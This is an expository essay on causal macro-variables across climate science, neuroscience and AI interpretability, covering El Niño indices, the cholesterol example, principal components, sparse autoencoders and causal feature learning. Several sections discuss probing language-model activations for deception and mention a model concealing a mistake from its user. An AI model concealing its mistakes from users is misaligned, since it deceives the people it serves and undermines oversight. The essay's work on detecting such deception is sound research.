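# Learning causal macro-variables in climate science and neuroscience, and what the methods offer for finding concepts in AI systems

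## What a causal macro-variable is

El Niño is a warming of the central and eastern Pacific along the equator that returns every three to seven years. In an ordinary year, winds from the east push surface water towards Indonesia, and cold water rises off South America to replace it. When those winds weaken, less cold water rises, the sea surface warms, and droughts and floods follow in many parts of the world. The World Meteorological Organization's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) ranks the current El Niño as the strongest since modern records began in 1950.

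El Niño is a single state that forecasters use to summarize measurements of temperature, wind and rain at thousands of places. No instrument measures it directly. The US Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* of 12 November 2026 (ENSO stands for El Niño–Southern Oscillation) lists a sea surface 2.5 °C warmer than normal in the central Pacific and 4.4 °C warmer than normal off South America. It also lists water at depth more than 10 °C warmer than normal, weakened easterly winds, heavy rain over the central Pacific and below-normal rain over Indonesia. The forecasters classified these conditions together as El Niño and put the chance of a strong or very strong event through January–March 2027 above 79%.

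Scientists in other fields compress their data in the same way. Neuroscientists turn recordings of many neurons into a few states that account for behaviour, and AI researchers look for concepts such as deception among the internal numbers of a neural network. In each case, researchers have to show that the coarse quantity has causal effects and isn't just a convenient label.

A *micro-variable* is a fine-grained measured quantity, such as the temperature at one grid point. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) describes each week of the equatorial Pacific with 990 micro-variables, 495 for wind and 495 for temperature. A *macro-variable* is a coarse variable computed from many micro-variables, and the *abstraction map* is the function that computes it. The map that the paper gives as standard comes from NOAA, the US ocean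 and weather agency. It averages the sea surface temperature over a strip of the central Pacific (the Niño 3.4 region), subtracts the normal value and takes a three-month mean. Above +0.5 °C the state is El Niño, below −0.5 °C it is La Niña, and in between it is neutral.

People chose that map and have altered it over the years. For instance, the indices in the centre's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) for October also subtract the average for the whole tropics. Any such map discards detail on purpose, so a Niño 3.4 reading of 2.4 °C could come from even warming across the strip, or from 4.0 °C in one half and 0.8 °C in the other.

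The last term, *intervention*, means setting a variable to some value x from outside, which causal modellers write do(x). This differs from observing that the variable has the value x, because whatever caused the observed value may have had other effects too.

### Parts and wholes

The warm water in the Niño 3.4 region is part of what El Niño consists of, not an effect of it. A gas is the clearest example of this relation. A litre of gas holds about 10²² molecules, as Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) note in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, and its temperature is proportional to their average energy of motion. The motion and the temperature are not two events, one following the other.

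Grosse-Wentrup, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-cognitive multilevel causal modeling*, make this argument about brains. If X causes Y, it must be possible in principle to set Y without changing X, which breaks the link between them. An experimenter can do this with two neurons by holding the second one's voltage fixed whatever the first does. Nobody can do it with a gas's temperature and the motion of its molecules or, if mental states are physical, with boredom and the neural activity it consists of. Philosophers call the relation in these last two cases constitution. Craver and Bechtel hold that causation occurs only within a level, and that apparent causation between levels is a mixture of within-level causation and constitution.

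Setting a macro-variable means setting its parts so that the abstraction map returns the wanted value. For example, a burner raises the temperature of a gas by speeding up its molecules. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, rejects the requirement that a clean intervention on the whole leave the parts unchanged, since it would make every upper-level variable causally inert by definition. That seems right, though there is still some limit on which variables can be set. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues require that someone could at least conceivably fix the variable from outside. A person's age fails this test because no intervention could change the time since birth.

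Many arrangements of molecular speeds give a gas the same temperature, and whether the gas ignites does not depend on which of them the burner produces. For some other macro-variables, the effect of a given value does depend on which underlying arrangement produces it.

### The cholesterol example

For years doctors considered total cholesterol in the blood a cause of heart disease. Rubenstein and colleagues describe studies that put patients on diets that changed it. Some studies found that higher total cholesterol raised the risk of heart disease, and others found that it lowered the risk. Total cholesterol is mainly the sum of low-density (LDL) and high-density (HDL) cholesterol, and different diets changed different parts of the total.

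*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) illustrates the problem with invented numbers. LDL and HDL are each low or high. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. The table gives the probability of heart disease under two sets of assumptions.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk if HDL protects and LDL harms | Risk if only the total matters |
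|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Suppose HDL protects against heart disease and a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The risk is 0.1 if the doctor uses a drug that raises HDL, but 0.8 if the drug raises LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call this manipulation *ambiguous* because "set the total to medium" does not specify which to raise. A randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity, because it would give only the risk for whichever drug it used, with no sign that another drug could have given the opposite answer.

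In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. Among people observed to have medium total cholesterol, most have high LDL rather than high HDL, so about 61% have heart disease, which differs from the rate under either drug. The same population shows how observing a variable differs from setting it. Learning that a patient has heart disease lowers the probability that their HDL is high from 20% to about 7%, but causing the disease, if that were possible, would leave the probability at 20%.

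Evidence since 2004 has made the protective effect of HDL look doubtful. The medical article *CANHEART* cites studies that use inherited gene variants as a natural experiment. A one-standard-deviation rise in HDL from such variants multiplied the odds of a heart attack by 0.93, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, although people with higher HDL have fewer heart attacks in observational data (an odds ratio of 0.62). The same genetic rise in LDL multiplied the odds by 2.13. Trials of drugs that raise HDL mostly disappointed, and *Achieving More Optimal Lipid Control with Non-Statin Lipid Lowering Therapy* attributes the modest benefit of one of them, anacetrapib, to its lowering of cholesterol other than HDL. The table's numbers therefore overstate the contrast between HDL and LDL, but the effect of raising total cholesterol is still ambiguous, because raising it through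 LDL does harm and raising it through HDL does roughly nothing.

Doctors have since changed the variable. The American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol* (2026) announces a guideline with goals for LDL and non-HDL cholesterol. Non-HDL cholesterol is still a sum, but it leaves out HDL, which behaves differently. Total cholesterol was a practical choice because, as *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) mentions, laboratories measure it directly, whereas they usually estimate LDL from the total, HDL and another blood fat. Ease of measurement can tempt people to pick a poor macro-variable.

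### Same coarse value, same effect

The requirement that total cholesterol fails is easy to write down. Let x₁ and x₂ be any two fine-grained states to which the abstraction map gives the same coarse value. Then for every outcome y,

P(y | do(x₁)) = P(y | do(x₂)).

In the table's last column, total cholesterol passes for heart disease, since both routes to "medium" give a risk of 0.3. Spirtes and Scheines add a second illness that depends only on HDL, with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. For that illness the two routes again give different risks, so total cholesterol fails. A macro-variable is therefore good or bad relative to an effect, and anyone who proposes one has to name the effect.

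Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, work out how demanding this is for weighted sums. Let the aggregate be A = α₁A₁ + … + αₖAₖ, and let one unit of part Aⱼ change the outcome by βⱼ. An intervention that raises A by one unit moves each part by some amount dⱼ, where the αⱼdⱼ must add up to 1. The expected effect is then

β₁d₁ + … + βₖdₖ.

Suppose a total is the sum of LDL and HDL, each with a weight of 1, and that a unit of LDL adds two points of risk while a unit of HDL removes one. Raising the total by one unit adds two points of risk if the increase is all LDL, removes one if it is all HDL, and adds half a point if it is split equally. The effect is the same however the total is raised only if each part's effect βⱼ is the same multiple of its weight αⱼ. Tsao and colleagues think that few real aggregates meet this condition. One of their examples is years of education,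 which combines kinds of schooling that surely affect wages differently.

Chalupka and colleagues concede that, for macro-variables in general, the strict form of the requirement holds only by mathematical coincidence. They think scientists who talk about macro-variables presuppose that it holds approximately. Their own method, causal feature learning, builds the groups from the effects instead of checking a sum that was already defined.

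*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) is more pessimistic and questions whether many everyday macro-variables satisfy even a weak version. Its example has four micro-variables, where X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂. The two Xs are averaged into one macro-variable and the two Ys into another. Someone who can intervene only on X₁ and Y₁ will find that the X average drives the Y average, while someone who can intervene only on X₂ and Y₂ will find the reverse. Even the direction of causation therefore depends on which interventions are available. The objection has force, but one can respond by stating the intervention along with the variable, and this narrower claim is often the only honest one. For example, one can claim only that total cholesterol *as this drug raises it* has a certain effect.

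### Is deception a macro-variable?

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers, each with many simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, applies a fixed function (often one that replaces negative values with zero) and passes the result, called its *activation*, to the layer above. The activations on a given input are the network's micro-variables, much as grid-point temperatures are the micro-variables of the Pacific.

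*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), a paper on the formal theory of matching detailed causal models to coarse ones, describes a network small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, which we can take to be 0 or 1. In the first layer, the first unit subtracts input two from input one, the second subtracts input one from input two, and both replace negative results with zero. Their activations are (0, 0) when the two inputs match, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) when they differ. We can define a macro-variable that has the value "same" when the two activations are equal and "different" when they are not. The fine-grained states (1, 0) and (0, 1) then share the value "different". The next layer uses only the sum of the two activations, so both states have identical effects on every later layer, and the requirement holds.

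It holds for states that the network can reach by itself. An experimenter could force both activations to 1, which no input can do. A naive map would return "same" because the two activations are equal, but the next layer would receive a sum that matching inputs never produce. Geiger and colleagues allow the map to assign no coarse value to such states.

Nobody specifies a variable such as "same or different" in advance for a large language model, so researchers often begin with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input or output from the activations. A probe for deception assigns the single value "deceptive" to many activation patterns, which makes it a candidate abstraction map. But its accuracy does not show that deception is a causal macro-variable. As Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues explain for brains, a pattern can predict behaviour because a hidden third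 factor drives both. Deception would be a causal macro-variable only if setting any of the activation patterns labelled "deceptive" had about the same effect on a named outcome, such as whether the model gives a false answer. This might not hold, because a model writing a villain's dialogue and a model concealing a mistake from its user could both score high on the probe and then behave quite differently. The probe's score would then, like total cholesterol, group together states that have different effects.

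### Access to climate, brains and networks

How far anyone can check this depends on the system.

| | Climate | Brains | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers can measure | Wind, temperature and rain on a grid, with a model filling the gaps | Some neurons, or averages over regions | Every activation |
| What they can set | Almost nothing, except in simulations | Some neurons, by current or electrical stimulation | Every activation |
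| How often they can repeat an experiment | Never with the real climate | Many trials, but never from an identical state | As often as computing time allows, from an identical start |
| Whether anyone knows the right answer | A standard definition exists, and scientists dispute it | No agreed list of cognitive states | Only for networks with a known design |

Climate records contain fewer independent observations than their size suggests. Chalupka and colleagues had 13,140 pairs of wind and temperature maps, but these were overlapping weekly averages from 36 years, long enough for perhaps five to twelve El Niños. Neuroscientists can run real experiments on brains, but *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) points out that the right choice of variables can remain open even when interventions are possible. It uses the example of total cholesterol to warn about merging neural measurements.

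Geiger and colleagues say that, for people who hold a network's weights, the only limit on observation and experiment is the computation the tools require. They also note that many authors have argued that even perfect access to a brain would leave most of the work of explanation undone. Networks have no advantage in the last row of the table. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues ask whether a headache and a sore back are two cognitive states or one state of pain, and find no accepted answer. The same question applies to a white lie and a concealed mistake. Climate researchers can at least score a new method against NOAA's index, but researchers studying deception inside a language model have only people's labels for what the model wrote.

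## Choosing the measurements, the effect and a first reduction of the data

People had to choose what NOAA's El Niño index would measure, and every search for a macro-variable, such as deception in a language model, begins with similar choices. Researchers have to choose which part of the system to measure, in how much detail, and which effect to explain. They usually then reduce the data to fewer numbers before looking for causes, and a poor choice at this stage can remove the variable they are looking for.

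### The effect

In 2015 aid organisations in Somalia and Kenya prepared for floods because a strong El Niño was under way, and earlier ones had brought heavy rain to the region between October and December. That year's rains were weaker and patchier than forecast. *Disentangling Regional Impacts of Joint Teleconnections Using Causal Representation Learning* (Spuler, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the Indian Ocean, where temperatures departed from normal less than forecasters expected. In a pattern called the Indian Ocean Dipole, one side of the ocean warms while the other cools. El Niño often triggers this pattern, but it can also occur without El Niño.

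Spuler and colleagues describe experiments in which MacLeod and colleagues replaced the sea temperatures in a forecasting model to test whether El Niño affects East African rain directly or only through the Indian Ocean. The influence through the Indian Ocean made the whole region wetter or drier. The Pacific's direct influence was weaker, and during El Niño it brought more rain off the coast and less inland.

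Using average rainfall over the region as the effect largely hides that direct influence, because the wet and dry parts cancel. Suppose one Pacific temperature pattern adds 10 mm of rain in the east and removes 10 mm in the west, while another changes nothing. The two patterns belong in the same group if the effect is average rainfall, but in different groups if it is the map of rainfall, so the choice of effect changes the Pacific macro-variable. Similarly, "gives a false answer" and "refuses to answer" are different effects in a language model, and one grouping of activations may not work for both.

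### Region, resolution, time and trend

Chalupka and colleagues treated wind as the cause and sea surface temperature as the effect, because climate experts think the winds drive the temperature. They used running weekly averages from a band of the Pacific within ten degrees of the equator, on a grid with 2.5-degree spacing. A finer grid would have kept more detail, but it would have added variables without increasing the number of El Niño events in the data.

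They also compared each week's wind with the same week's temperature, with no time lag. They call the choice of lag subtle because El Niño has neither a regular period nor a fixed duration. The experts they consulted thought zero was a reasonable start. Without a lag, the data cannot show which came first, so the direction of causation depends entirely on the experts' view.

Researchers normally subtract the average for the time of year from climate data, because the difference between summer and winter can otherwise dominate the other variation. Chalupka and colleagues describe doing this only when they scored their result against Niño 3.4, so two of the four temperature states they found, warm and cold water off the American coast, may partly reflect the seasons.

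Deciding whether to remove a long-term trend is harder, because the trend can hide the year-to-year changes or be part of what matters. Spuler and colleagues removed only each region's average trend, to keep changes in the pattern of warming. They then repeated the analysis with no trend removed and with a separate trend removed at every grid point, and found no major difference in the estimated effects. Repeating the analysis in this way takes little extra work and should be routine.

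Scaling also affects how much each measurement counts. Dividing the values at each grid point by that point's own variability makes all points count equally. Spuler and colleagues instead divided by the average variability of the whole field, so that waters that vary more would count for more. In recordings of neurons, a few fast-firing cells can have an outsized influence. For this reason, *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, a paper on separating the signals in such recordings, leaves out neurons with average rates above 50 spikes per second.

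The same paper shows how the mix of conditions can create structure, using a small example with two unrelated task settings that have two values each. With ten data points for every combination, the two measured variables have a correlation of zero. With 100 points for two of the combinations and ten for the others, the correlation rises to 0.8. For a network, the choice of prompts is as much a part of the measurement as the choice of layer. A collection of prompts in which most of the lies are also long answers would make deception correlate with length in the same way.

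### Indices and regions drawn in advance

The simplest way to shrink the data is for an expert to draw a box on a map, such as Niño 3.4. The Dipole Mode Index is the departure from normal in a box in the western Indian Ocean minus the departure in a box in the east. Anyone can compute such an index, and two groups with the same data will get the same number. Values from different decades are comparable if the definition stays the same.

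An index stays the same whatever effect is being studied, though, and Spuler and colleagues warn that it may average out the signal of interest. As with total cholesterol, the same value can hide differences that matter: different temperature patterns can give the same Niño 3.4 or Dipole Mode Index and yet have different effects on land, including on East African rain.

Neuroscientists do much the same with an *atlas*, a published map that divides the brain into regions by anatomy or typical activity. They average the signal within each region and work with the averages. This makes brains comparable, but the atlas's borders can cut through a functional area that sits slightly elsewhere in a particular person. Neuroscientists can instead use a task to locate a region in each person. For example, they might show a volunteer pictures of faces and houses, find the patch of brain that responds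 more to the faces, and use that patch in later experiments. The region then fits the individual, but it depends on which pictures were compared, since a patch that responds more to faces than to houses might just be responding to round things.

Matching anatomy doesn't guarantee matching function either. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the connections between them. In *Universality of macroscopic neuronal dynamics in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Brennan and Proekt (2017) analysed recordings from five genetically identical worms. Some neurons with the same name showed consistent differences in behaviour between worms, although the worms' overall brain dynamics were alike.

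### Principal components

Principal components replace the expert's box with patterns computed from the data. Let x(t) be the list of measurements at time t, one for each grid point or neuron, with each one's average subtracted. The covariance matrix C holds the average product of every pair of measurements. The components are the directions eₖ that C stretches without turning:

C eₖ = μₖ eₖ, with aₖ(t) = x(t) · eₖ.

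Here aₖ(t) is the strength of component k at time t, and μₖ is the variance of that strength. Dividing μₖ by the sum of all the μ's gives the component's share of the total variance. The first component is the direction that captures the most variance (Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues, 2009, *Empirical Orthogonal Functions*). Each later component is the direction at right angles to all the earlier ones that captures the most of the remaining variance. Climate scientists call the pattern eₖ an *empirical orthogonal function*, or EOF.

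Keeping the first few principal components gives the smallest average squared error of any linear summary of that size, so they are well suited to compression. Reading a single component as a cause, however, leads to mistakes.

In a simple example, two independent sources, A and B, each with a variance of 1, warm two places, west and east. A unit of A warms the west by 2 degrees and the east by 1, and a unit of B warms the west by 1 degree and the east by 2. The temperature at each place has a variance of 2² + 1² = 5, and the covariance between the two temperatures is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. The principal components of this covariance matrix are easy to find by hand.

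| | West | East | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Source B | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| First component | 0.71 | 0.71 | 90% |
| Second component | 0.71 | −0.71 | 10% |

Each component mixes the two sources in equal parts, so neither component matches a source. The strength of the first is proportional to A + B and that of the second to A − B. In the first component both places warm equally, while in the second one place cools as the other warms, which neither source ever causes.

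Now suppose that rainfall somewhere else depends on A alone. The first component holds 90% of the variance in temperature but accounts for only half the variance in rainfall. The second accounts for the other half, so a researcher who dropped it because it holds only 10% of the temperature variance would lose that half. The first component would also make a poor macro-variable for rainfall, because raising it through A increases rainfall but raising it through B doesn't. Spuler and colleagues, citing a 2002 paper by Dommenget and Latif, warn that such components need not have a physical meaning. In their own analysis, the first principal component of East African rainfall did not reveal the contrast between coast and interior.

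*Rotation* is the usual remedy. It turns the retained components together until each is concentrated in a few places, on the assumption that real sources are local. In the example, whether rotation recovers the true sources depends on a convention about scaling. If each pattern is first multiplied by the standard deviation of its strength (3 and 1), the patterns become (2.12, 2.12) and (0.71, −0.71), and turning them by 45 degrees gives the true sources, (2, 1) and (1, 2). If the patterns keep their original unit length, the same turn gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the west alone and the east alone.

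Even the successful version worked partly by luck, because the example is symmetrical. Turning the scaled patterns by any other angle would reproduce the variances and covariances equally well, and 45 degrees was chosen because it gave concentrated patterns. Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026) call the choice of rotation subjective in *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, a comparison of methods. *Independent component analysis* is meant to do better by looking for sources that are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated. Shields and colleagues note that it needs sources whose values don't follow a bell curve.

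#### Components of a changing system

The requirement of right angles also causes trouble in describing how a system changes over time. The Climate Data Guide's *Empirical Orthogonal Function (EOF) Analysis and Rotated EOF Analysis* lists it first among the obstacles to a physical interpretation. Monahan and colleagues study a two-variable system that settles back after random kicks. One pattern of disturbance fades ten times faster than the other, and the angle between them can vary. When that angle is 70 degrees, their equations put the first principal component 46 degrees from the nearer pattern. The components match the system's own patterns only if those patterns are at right angles and the kicks have no spatial structure, which Monahan and colleagues expect to be rare in the atmosphere and ocean.

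Their clearest example is El Niño. The first principal component of tropical Pacific sea temperature looks much like the map of a mature El Niño or La Niña, but the disturbances that grow into strong events look little like it. To start an El Niño, one would therefore have to push the ocean in a different direction from this component.

Components can also change order. Shields and colleagues studied two pressure patterns over the Southern Hemisphere that account for nearly the same share of variance in observations. In repeated simulations with climate models, the second and third components swapped patterns in 0% to 93% of runs, depending on the model. Subtracting the average response to outside influences such as greenhouse gases lowered the rate from 93% to 43% in one model but raised it from 15% to 32% in another. These percentages vary with the sample of runs, so they are weak evidence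 about any particular model. But because the order can change between runs, "the second component" is not a reliable name for a variable. North's rule of thumb is a common check for whether the gap between two components' variances is larger than sampling error could produce.

Smooth data can also make principal components look like waves when nothing oscillates. Suppose that each of many neurons gives a single brief burst, and the bursts differ only in timing. No neuron oscillates, yet the principal components over time look like waves. This happens because the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the patterns that the matrix only rescales. When the covariance between two moments depends mainly on how far apart they are, as it does here, those patterns are roughly waves. The result comes from Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, and Dyer and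 Kording (2023) present it in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. Slow change over time or space is nearly universal, as they point out, so wavy components alone are very weak evidence of a rhythm in the brain.

Brennan and Proekt found that two components accounted for about 60% of the fluctuations in the worms' neural activity. A simple model of how activity moved through the plane of those components reproduced each worm's behaviour well. The same model failed badly when they put all five worms into one shared set of components, mainly because paths that stay separate within a single worm became tangled. Another reason was that only 15 neurons had been identified in every worm.

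### Sparse autoencoders

A language model layer with 512 units has at most 512 principal components. Researchers suspect that such a layer represents many more concepts, since a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. To look for these concepts, they usually use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites the layer's activations as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. For example, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,192 features for a layer of 512 units.

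Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as two steps. Let h be the list of activations. An encoder computes the strengths z of all the features, and a decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, and σ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero and keeps the rest positive. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

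‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction ĥ. The second is a penalty, often the sum of the strengths, weighted by α. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

The two sources of warming show why sparsity can help. Suppose A and B are usually off and rarely on together, and the penalty is the sum of the features' strengths. When only A is on, the state is (2, 1). Describing it with one feature in A's true direction gives a penalty of √5, or about 2.24, while describing it as "west" plus "east" gives 2 + 1 = 3. The penalty favours the true source, and the features need not be at right angles. But when A and B are both on, the state is (3, 3), and the penalty is 4.47 with the two true features and 4.24 with a single feature for the combination. If the two sources often occur together, the autoencoder can therefore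 lower the penalty by learning this third feature.

#### Do two runs find the same features?

If the features were the network's own concepts, retraining the autoencoder from different random starting weights should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with the same data in the same order. They paired the features of two runs and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too, where 1 means identical directions. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders and counted how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others. Lim and colleagues trained three autoencoders for each of several values of k.

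In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) instead varied the amount of training data and compared each resulting autoencoder with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Study | Network | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | 30% of features shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 33,000 features | 42% shared by two runs |
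| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,000 features | An average feature reappears in about 75% of other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,000 features | 64%, 56% and 3% found in all three runs, for k = 64, 128 and 256 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 2% strict matches after 5 million tokens, 29% after 50 million |

The matching rule explains little of the spread, since Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches when they switched to one-to-one pairing. The settings matter more. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement with larger dictionaries and more active features, and more agreement with longer training. An older design with a penalty on the sum of strengths was more stable than TopK. At k = 256, where agreement collapsed, only about a fifth of the features fired often enough to count as live, and even among those only 16% were stable.

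Autoencoders that reconstruct activations well can still learn different features. Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference but shared less than half of its features. They also prove that two runs will converge on the same features given enough data. The proof assumes that training succeeds and that only one set of features is optimal, and the second assumption is in doubt.

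Gerasimov and colleagues offer the best account of what goes wrong. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Those that almost never reappeared tended to fire rarely and to respond to surface details such as fragments of words, but together they spanned nearly the same region of activation space in every run. As in the rotation problem, the data determine the plane that contains A and B, but the choice of axes within it can depend on the starting point. For the features that almost never reappeared, the region as a whole is a better candidate for a macro-variable than any single direction in it.

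The unstable features also mattered less to the model's next-word predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for their firing less often, and the predictions still worsened much less. *PhysSAE (2026)*, which applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, also reports poor agreement between runs, with a mean cosine similarity of about 0.35 for matched features. But its measure of how localised the causal effects are stayed stable when the physics networks themselves were retrained.

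Repeating the training several times takes a lot of compute, but Lim and colleagues may have found a way to avoid it. They used six statistics from a single run to predict which features would recur in other runs. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked them correctly about 87% of the time, compared with 61% when using only how often the features fired. The most informative statistic was how close a feature lies to its neighbours in the dictionary. Features with close neighbours were more likely to recur than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected.

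Readable descriptions are much weaker evidence. Paulo and Belrose found features in one run that had no counterpart in the other but still had clear and accurate descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or firing patterns were constrained to random values. The trained versions scored 0.90 for interpretability and the random ones 0.87. For editing the model's behaviour, the scores were 0.72 and 0.73. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. A researcher who finds a feature labelled "deception" learns rather little from the label and its interpretability score, and should at least check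 whether the feature appears in another run.

### When to reduce first

The best reason to reduce the measurements before asking about causes is that data are scarce. With 990 measurements a week and at most a dozen El Niños, nobody can estimate the effect of every wind pattern separately. Using an index or a few components also makes sense when many groups need a common measure, or when nobody yet knows which effect to ask about. Scarcity matters much less for artificial neural networks, because researchers can generate as many activations as they can pay for. The remaining reason to reduce them is that people can't read thousands of numbers at once, and a sparse autoencoder is then a reasonable way to get ideas about which concepts to test.

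Using a known effect to guide the reduction is usually better than ignoring it. Chalupka and colleagues found El Niño when they grouped the temperature maps by their relation to the winds, but not when they grouped them without regard to the winds. Spuler and colleagues go further and learn the reduced variables and the links between them at the same time.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* does something similar with the labels of an experiment. In one of its four sets of recordings, monkeys felt two vibrations in turn and then reported a decision. The method first averages each neuron's activity over everything except, say, the stimulus. It then looks for a few combinations of neurons that can reconstruct those averages, with a penalty for activity that comes from other sources. The paper scores each component by the share of its variance that comes from its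 largest single source, whether that is the stimulus, the decision, their interaction or the passage of time. In the vibration task, the average score was 0.55 for single neurons, 0.76 for ordinary principal components and 0.98 for demixed components. The other recordings, from monkeys and rats, gave similar figures.

However, such a method can only separate cases that somebody has labelled differently. If the label "deceptive" covers both role-play and real concealment, the resulting direction will not distinguish them. An unguided reduction might keep them apart or discard both.

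Researchers can test directly whether a reduction has discarded the signal by predicting the effect from the full data and from the reduced data, then comparing the results. In the warming example, the first component alone would account for 50% of the rainfall and both together for all of it. In a network, researchers can also put the reconstructed activations back into the model and observe its behavior. Gerasimov and colleagues did this with next-word prediction as the measure. That measure is too coarse for a rare concept, since a reconstruction could lose deception entirely and barely change the average error over ordinary text. The comparison has to use the effect being studied, such as how often the model still gives the false answer.

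## Grouping fine-grained states by what they cause

Once researchers have named an effect, *causal feature learning* puts two fine-grained states in the same group if they have the same influence on it. The groups become the values of the macro-variable. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) introduced the method with images as the causes and the behaviour of a person, animal or neuron as the effect.

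A neuroscientist who wants to know what makes a neuron fire usually starts with a guess, such as female faces, and prepares pictures to test it. If the guess is wrong, the neuroscientist may never learn from those pictures what the neuron responds to. Causal feature learning starts from a broad set of pictures and recorded responses, and groups the pictures by the responses that go with them.

### Observing a state and setting it

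The *observational partition* puts two states x₁ and x₂ in the same group if, for every outcome y,

P(y | x₁) = P(y | x₂).

The *causal partition* compares interventions instead:

P(y | do(x₁)) = P(y | do(x₂)).

The second equation is the requirement that total cholesterol failed, now used as a rule for building a variable.

A small example shows how the two partitions can differ. Suppose x₁ to x₄ are four equally common wind patterns, and Y is 1 if heavy rain follows. A distant ocean that nobody measures is warm (Z = 1) half the time and influences both the wind and the rain. The probability of heavy rain after x₁ or x₂ is 0.2, whether the ocean is warm or cool. After x₃ or x₄, it is 0.3 if the ocean is cool and 0.9 if it is warm.

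| Wind pattern | Chance that the ocean is warm, given the pattern | Chance of rain if observed | Chance of rain if set |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5/12 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x₂ | 5/12 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x₃ | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| x₄ | 5/6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

x₄ is a sign that the ocean is warm, so the observed chance of rain is 1/6 × 0.3 + 5/6 × 0.9 = 0.8. For x₃ it is 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.5. If someone could impose either pattern on the atmosphere, the ocean would still be warm with probability 0.5, and the chance of rain would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6 for both. The observed difference between x₃ and x₄ therefore comes entirely from the ocean. Grouping the patterns by the observed chance of rain gives three groups, but grouping them by the chance of rain under intervention gives two.

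Even when a causal group is correct, its probabilities have to come from experiments. Merging x₃ and x₄ gives the right group, but the ocean still influences the observed data for that group. Rain follows 65% of the observed cases of x₃ or x₄, compared with 60% of cases in which someone sets either pattern. Chalupka and colleagues make the same point with images that are either all black or all white.

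### Why a few experiments can be enough

In the example, each causal group consists of whole observational groups. If researchers could count on this, they would need to test only one state from each observational group. They could set that state, measure the effect and merge the groups whose results match. The wind example would take three experiments instead of four. The reduction is much larger for images, because even 100 black or white pixels can form about 10³⁰ images. If these fall into four observational groups, four experiments would be enough, though each needs repeated trials to estimate a probability.

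The *Causal Coarsening Theorem* gives conditions under which the shortcut almost always works. The theorem uses one more grouping, the *confounding partition*, which puts two states x₁ and x₂ together if they are equally likely given each value z of the hidden variable, so that P(x₁ | z) = P(x₂ | z). Among all the probability distributions that share a given causal partition and a given confounding partition, those in which an observational group contains states from more than one causal group have *measure zero*, meaning they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area on a page.

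The wind example produces such an exception if the chance of rain after x₁ or x₂ is 0.5 instead of 0.2. The observed chances are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so x₁, x₂ and x₃ form one observational group. But setting x₁, x₂ or x₃ gives chances of rain of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, respectively. A researcher who tested only x₁ would wrongly conclude that x₃ has the same effect.

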